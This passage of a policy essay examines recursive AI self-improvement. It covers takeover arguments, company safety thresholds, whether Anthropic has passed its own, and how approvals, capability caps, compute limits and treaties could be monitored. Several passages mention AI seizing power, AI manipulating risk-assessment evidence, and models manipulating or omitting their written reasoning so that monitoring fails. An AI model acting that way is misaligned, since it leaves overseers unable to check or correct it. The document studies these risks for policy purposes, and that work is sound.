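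Thorstad argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom justifies the growth that an intelligence explosion would require. If he is right, people may never face AI++. But Chalmers's warning about values already applies to AI+. He expects a powerful AI+ with the wrong values to lead to disaster by human standards. For example, if it valued scientific progress but was neutral about whether people existed, he would not expect them to survive in the long run.

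Higher intelligence might improve an AI's values. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral, while David Hume held that reason is compatible with any values. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. If Kant is right, a low limit on self-improvement could leave an AI powerful enough to do great harm but not rational enough to see why it shouldn't.

Bostrom's argument depends more on an intelligence explosion than Carlsmith's does. As *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) reconstructs it, a single AI rewrites itself, rapidly becomes far more intelligent, and then seizes control of the world at people's expense. The paper's reply concerns recalcitrance, meaning how strongly a system resists further improvement. It argues that better algorithms alone can't produce an explosion, and that the cost of getting more hardware and data would limit other improvements. If so, a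 single system is less likely to get far ahead of all the others. But the reply doesn't weaken Carlsmith's argument, in which many systems can gain power together. The reply also suggests that the people who control chips and data would have more influence over the risk than AI researchers would.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, combines four claims: AI could improve itself very quickly by human standards, an intelligent system can have almost any goal, human values are too complicated to express in a simple instruction, and most goals give an AI reason to gather resources and protect its goals from change. Together, these claims imply that the future could depend mostly on whether people give the right goals to the first AI that improves itself this quickly.

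Yudkowsky expects an AI's improvements to its own code to hit a ceiling. An AI in a hurry would still try them before building chip factories, because it could reinvest the gains so quickly. An improvement of 0.1 percent an hour compounds to about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than the return on an investment that grows 100-fold in that time. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI then designs new molecular machines, and exactly where its improvement stops hardly matters once it is more powerful than the rest of the world economy.

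The scenario uses protein structure prediction as an example of the ability that would take the AI past this threshold. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become very good at it without any such result, though it is a specialised tool and not a self-improving agent. The example seems to have set the threshold too low. Yudkowsky's argument can still hold if the threshold is higher, provided AI reaches it.

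Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes AI will become infinitely capable. Chalmers describes a process with ever shorter generations, in which speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years, but he adds that the laws of physics rule this out. Even in this most extreme kind of explosion, the danger would arrive long before the four years ended.

### How high would be dangerous?

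Conitzer found that people at an AI safety event in October 2026 proposed very different conditions for allowing recursive self-improvement, and suspects that they were imagining different results. Apart from the possibility that the process fizzles out, Conitzer distinguishes three levels:

- AI is a much stronger version of today's. It hacks systems and proves theorems with ease, but mostly stays in the digital world.
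- AI acts widely in the physical world, perhaps running robot factories that build more factories, and people can still follow its reasoning.
- AI understands the world in ways that people can't grasp, so they can't give it useful feedback even if it asks for their opinion.

Conitzer compares people at the last level to a dog whose owner asks it whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show that it wants dinner, but that hardly helps with the decision.

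All three levels are finite, and the arguments about danger don't correspond neatly to them. Stronger hacking is enough for serious misuse. People could become unable to check AI's work because there is too much of it, even before its ideas become incomprehensible. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that AI might destroy humanity quickly either by reaching exceptional ability or because highly destructive ideas are available to minds only slightly beyond ours. Nobody knows whether such ideas exist, but if they do, even quite a low ceiling on AI ability would offer little protection.

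### Three places to stop

Three cases show how much depends on a limit to improvement. In the first, AI research reaches twice today's speed and never gets faster. In the second, AI becomes far more capable than people over several decades and then stops improving. In the third, it reaches that same level within months. The second and third cases have the same limit, so any difference between them comes from speed.

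| Argument | Research doubles in speed, then holds steady | Far above people, over decades | The same height in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Holds | Holds, with time to build defences | Stronger |
| Harmful subgoals | Holds | Holds, with time to correct them | Stronger |
| AI takes power | Holds if ordinary progress goes far enough | Holds, with more warning | Stronger |
| Nobody can check the work | Holds if ordinary progress goes far enough | Holds | Stronger |
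| Gradual loss of control | Holds if ordinary progress goes far enough | At its strongest | Weaker |
| Slow institutions | Milder | Weak | At its strongest |
| Decisive lead | Milder | Weak | At its strongest |
| Inherited flaw | Holds | Holds, with longer to find it | Holds, with little time to find it |
| Superintelligence through self-improvement | Fails | Holds | Holds |

AI can keep becoming more capable even if the speed of research is limited. Anthropic's models are already improving about twice as fast as they were before late 2025, so doubling the current pace would make it about four times the old one. Five years at that pace would bring about 20 years of progress at the old rate. AI could cross the thresholds in Carlsmith's and Christiano's arguments during that time without an intelligence explosion. If capability also stopped near today's level, misuse and harmful subgoals would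 still be dangers, but most of the other arguments would fail unless present systems have already crossed the relevant thresholds.

This case would also require the acceleration to end soon, and such forecasts have a poor record. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz also cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. A trend line is weak evidence about when the trend will stop, but it gives no reason to expect a stop at exactly twice today's speed.

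If AI improves slowly but eventually reaches a very high level, people have decades to study each generation, pass laws and repair mistakes, so the arguments about response times are much weaker. The arguments about checking AI's work remain as strong, because AI still ends up far more capable than the people who check it. Christiano's story fits this case best because society has time to hand over one job after another, and each handover may look sensible at the time.

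If AI reaches the same level of capability in months, nearly every argument gets stronger, but gradual loss of control becomes less relevant because AI has little time to spread through the economy. Christiano expects the same basic problems to arise inside an AI laboratory instead. Yudkowsky doesn't think a very fast take-off is inevitably good or bad, because so much depends on the AI's goals. But it leaves developers much less opportunity to correct those goals if they got them wrong.

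### Time, and help from AI

Bounded or slow improvement can therefore help a great deal without removing the danger. Mistakes that would be fatal within weeks may be repairable over years. The world outside the laboratory may also slow AI's effects. According to Anthropic's essay on self-improvement, which Conitzer quotes, more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use" and can't bring elections forward. But slow elections can also delay a response to AI, so the same obstacles may hold back the benefits and the safeguards more than the harm.

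AI can speed up safety research too. Suppose that at the old pace, the necessary safety work would take 10 years and dangerous AI would arrive in 12. If AI makes both safety research and AI development four times as fast, the safety work takes two and a half years and dangerous AI arrives after three. The safety work still finishes first, but its margin shrinks from two years to six months.

Now suppose that one of the 10 years consists of public debate and lawmaking, which AI can't speed up. The safety work then takes

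9/4 + 1 = 3.25 years,

and finishes three months too late. If AI made the other nine years of safety work six times as fast instead of four, the total would be two and a half years, which is early enough. So what matters is how much AI helps safety compared with capability, and how much of the work has to wait for people.

Conitzer welcomes AI's help with safety research but doubts that people can hand it over entirely. If they do, building the automated researcher is the last alignment work they do themselves, and they have to get it right without a clear idea of what could go wrong. Leading AI models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and Conitzer isn't sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. If self-improvement goes ahead anyway, Conitzer would rather have an automated safety process than none, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". People could keep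 more control by having AI run the experiments and search for flaws while judging the results themselves, as long as they can tell whether the results are right.

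## What limits on self-improvement have been proposed or adopted, and could they hold?

AI companies and governments have adopted limits that apply to self-improvement. Most require safeguards, reports or outside reviews, and few require anyone to stop. Each limit depends on somebody noticing when a company passes it. Anthropic may already have passed one of its own limits, though people who have studied the evidence disagree.

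### What the companies count as dangerous

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework with thresholds for AI that automates AI research.

| Framework | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research | Closer monitoring, security research and reviewed risk reports. A delay only in some competitive situations |
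| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High: AI helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
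| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | Stronger security, and a reviewed case for safety before release or large-scale internal use |

These definitions differ widely. A company whose progress had doubled in speed because of AI could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's Critical level, which would require a step that took 20 weeks in 2024 to take four. Google DeepMind doesn't quantify "substantially", so an outsider can't easily tell when the company has reached its threshold.

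A threshold on the speed of progress also gives a late warning. Cotra estimates that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the discovery of better algorithms two to three times, because training compute also contributes to progress. If researchers' labour and experiment compute matter equally to those discoveries, AI must have sped up the labour by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra's best guess is about ten times, because ideas have also been getting harder to find. A company could therefore automate much of its research before reaching the threshold.

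### Has Anthropic passed its own threshold?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines a doubled pace by results rather than effort. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. At a doubled pace, one year would bring two years' worth of progress, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration.

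Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, AI doesn't cross the threshold if it merely offsets a slowdown, because the slowdown and AI's speedup might keep cancelling out. For example, AI could double the pace of progress without crossing the threshold if that pace would otherwise have halved. That rule is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. But if a temporary chip shortage caused the slowdown, progress could jump to twice its old pace as soon as the shortage ended.

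Tests of ability also became less informative over the year, so the pace of progress mattered more as evidence. In February, models had already mastered most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, and METR found that the company's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

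Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. The public version put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the company could plausibly have exceeded two overall. Readers of the public version could easily have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did.

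In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra recounts that in the same week Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its investigation or see the unredacted findings.

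Cotra's reading is defensible. METR estimates that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, and the policy requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of this. Even the lowest estimate of AI's share given two sections earlier, 44 percent, arguably meets that condition. The comparison with the past is less certain. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, and the policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained pace, which would make the ratio smaller. Anthropic must also judge whether the trend will accelerate further, and most of the evidence on that is redacted.

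Under the policy, a doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it. A company that tells investors it may soon meet the threshold is therefore already close to meeting it, depending on how likely it considers that outcome. Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been met.

Outside evaluators can question that decision, but largely on the company's terms. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto their review, but the review appeared without redactions and with its conclusions unchanged.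 Encouragingly, these reviewers were willing to disagree with the company in public, but a company with something to hide could use the same editing and veto rights to weaken or block criticism.

### What a crossing would change

If Anthropic decided that it had crossed the threshold, it would not have to stop. Its plans for this stage include doing ambitious security research, logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, and systematically testing its models' behaviour. It would also need a full outside review of any risk report whose public version left out important information.

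The policy requires a delay in only two competitive situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at this level can make such an argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither condition is likely to apply in a close race between companies that reveal little about their safeguards. In all other situations, Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" a pause when this would make its models safer.

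Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. According to Semafor, they committed Anthropic to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and one executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means the old pledge was never as firm as many readers assumed.

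Anthropic rightly warns in the policy that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, it might also be able to manipulate the results. It therefore recommends that analyses at this stage consider whether much of the key evidence is suspect. The August report already included Claude's review of the misalignment risk assessment. This could catch mistakes that people miss, but it can't replace a review by someone who doesn't depend on Claude's honesty.

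An OpenAI model has already reached a Critical level, though for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to do so, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Kahn reports that OpenAI had paused some training after the July attack on Hugging Face and tightened its internal security when early evidence about Astra came in. OpenAI then released the model with stronger safeguards.

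Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. The rules in the title are the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI began to rewrite as Astra approached the Critical level. Both companies have therefore revised their rules just as their models came close to a limit. Sometimes no one understands what a rule should have covered until then, but that is also when a company has the most to gain from loosening it.

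### Approvals, speed limits, pauses and bans

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn reports that Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing the companies' frameworks.

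OpenAI has since proposed shared limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, the limits would rise as confidence in safety grows, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each limit before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left open where the first limit would be and how a developer would pass the check.

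Others would allow recursive self-improvement to start only under certain conditions. The working group that Conitzer joined in October filled a spreadsheet with such conditions, from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. One person assigned to the group declined to take part because no list of conditions seemed reasonable to them.

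Any of these limits needs something to measure and somebody able to measure it.

| Limit | What to measure | Who could do it | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each step | Which changes a person approved, and on what evidence | The company, or an auditor with its logs | A change with no approval, or approvals too quick to be real |
| Cap on capability gain per month | Scores on a fixed set of tests | An evaluator with access to unreleased models | Scores that rise too fast for several months |
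| Pause at a set level | Whether a model has reached that level | The same evaluator | Training continues after a model passes |
| Limit on research compute | Chips, electricity and running time | Chip owners, cloud companies or inspectors | Missing chips, or power use that nobody can explain |
| Ban on self-improvement | What each training loop does and what it is for | Inspectors who can read the code and the results | Often it wouldn't, without a method for telling the loops apart |

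Approval is the easiest of these to record, but it quickly uses up people's time. Kahn reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of their own. If each day of agent work contained 30 steps that needed approval, and each took five minutes to check, a researcher would spend nearly eight hours a day on approvals. People could instead approve only large steps, such as starting a training run or deploying a new version inside the company, but each approval would then cover much more work that they hadn't seen.

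Approvals also depend on whether people can see what a model is doing. OpenAI has relied partly on reading the reasoning models write as they work. Pachocki warns that this is becoming less reliable, because advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning and sometimes complete long tasks without writing any.

A cap on monthly gains would limit speed directly, but small gains are hard to measure. Suppose a rule allows a gain of 1.5 points a month on some index of capability, and each score has a standard error of one point, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.4. A developer that gained three points a month, twice the limit, would appear to comply about one month in seven. A developer that gained only one point a month would appear to break the rule in more than a third of months. Measuring gains over six months would nearly eliminate both kinds of error,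 but by then the faster developer would have made a year's permitted progress.

The choice of index matters too. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is easy to compare over time, but a new harness can make an agent much more capable without changing the model's perplexity. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score this way.

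A pause at a fixed capability level does not require measuring speed, but someone still has to know when a model reaches that level. Kinniment and colleagues found the relevant abilities getting harder to measure, so a model could pass the level before its developer detected it. Stopping some distance below the dangerous level would help, but developers would have to give up useful models on uncertain evidence.

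Computing power is easier to measure than capability. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed would take about five years to reach that limit on training. The monitoring threshold is low because many small hidden clusters could otherwise do the work of a large one.

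A fixed limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same chips can do 27 times as much after three years, so the limit would have to shrink to stay effective. The MIRI draft would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. This restriction is much harder to enforce, because people can do the research on a whiteboard or an ordinary computer.

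In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. A ban on recursive self-improvement would have to define it, and Conitzer notes that AI already speeds up the creation of new models while people do some of the steps. Working as an ordinary user, Conitzer also asked an AI to train the largest language model it could. After a single prompt, it trained a small one from scratch, then tried to improve it. Taken literally, a ban on AI that builds and improves AI would cover this harmless experiment.

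Telling harmless training loops from dangerous ones is an unsolved problem. Chen and colleagues' 2026 survey found that methods for showing that a loop is not self-improving are missing. An agent that cuts a company's training costs may be doing ordinary engineering or helping to build its own successor, and the code could be identical in both cases. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to know what the company did with the resulting model. For now, limits on chips or on large training runs are more practical than a ban that depends on recognising self-improvement.

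### When a race is a Prisoner's Dilemma

A limit that works technically can still fail if each company expects its rivals to ignore it. Conitzer's two-player game from the previous section helps show when this would happen. The table gives one player's total payoff, counting a gain of 1 for starting a programme and a loss of r for each programme that either player starts. In the last column, a second programme adds no further risk.

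| | r = ¼ | r = ¾ | r = 1½ | r = 1½, shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | ½ | −½ | −2 | −½ |
| Only this player starts | ¾ | ¼ | −½ | −½ |
| Only the other player starts | −¼ | −¾ | −1½ | −1½ |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At r = ¾, the players are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. At r = ¼, both players go ahead and benefit, so there is no dilemma, at least for them. At r = 1½ with separate risks, going ahead is a mistake even for a player who cares only about itself.

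The last column is a Stag Hunt, a game in which the best choice depends on what the other player does. Conitzer thinks this resembles the argument some people give for going ahead because the rival will do it anyway. It also resembles Anthropic's reason for giving up unconditional commitments, which was that if a careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace.

Conitzer suspects that reality lies between the two extremes. Suppose a second programme adds half as much risk as the first, so that two together cause damage of 1.5r. If both players start, each gets 1 − 1.5r, and the game is as follows:

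- Below r = ⅔, both start and both benefit.
- Between ⅔ and 1, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- Between 1 and 2, it is a Stag Hunt.
- Above 2, neither has a reason to start.

People who disagree about whether the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore just disagree about r or about how much the risks overlap.

In a Stag Hunt, a player who is confident that the other will hold back has no reason to cheat, so good information may be all an agreement needs. But Conitzer suggests that companies may expect one another to push ahead simply because they always did so when AI was less dangerous.

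In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement needs penalties as well. At r = ¾, with separate risks, a player gains ¼ by starting whatever the other does. A penalty deters this only if

chance of detection × penalty > ¼.

The penalty has to exceed half of a programme's benefit if inspectors detect half of all breaches, and five times the benefit if they detect one in 20. Weak monitoring would therefore require penalties so large that governments might hesitate to impose them.

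Real races also have more than two players. Besides the leading companies, Conitzer lists several start-ups working on self-improvement, including Recursive, which works on nothing else. An agreement among the largest companies would not cover these start-ups, although a limit on computing power could still restrain them.

### What governments have adopted

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from models the company uses internally, which is where self-improvement would happen. Companies also have to report serious safety incidents to the state. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If a self-improvement programme were worth $1 billion to a company in the game above, the expected penalty would have to exceed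 $250 million to deter it.

A legal duty to follow a framework doesn't automatically cover every promise a company has made. Anthropic keeps separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that could pose risks across society, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose them. The law's accompanying code of practice lists self-improvement, and AI that creates or improves other AI by itself, as possible ways of losing control. Developers who sign the code must assess these risks and define the levels they consider unacceptable, so, as in California, there is no common limit.

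Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Its commitments are voluntary, so it puts no legally binding limit on self-improvement.

International rules are still only proposals. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements, shared ways to report incidents, and compatible national standards. The company published it days before its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the United Nations Security Council (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). Common measurements would be a useful start, since a limit of twice the normal pace means little if every company calculates the normal pace differently.

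Governments could also use their existing powers to find out how close companies are to the limits they have set for themselves. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the evidence on acceleration that the company removed from METR's public report. Anthropic worries that publishing this evidence would help rivals go faster, but that concern is much weaker if the evidence goes to a committee that can keep it confidential.
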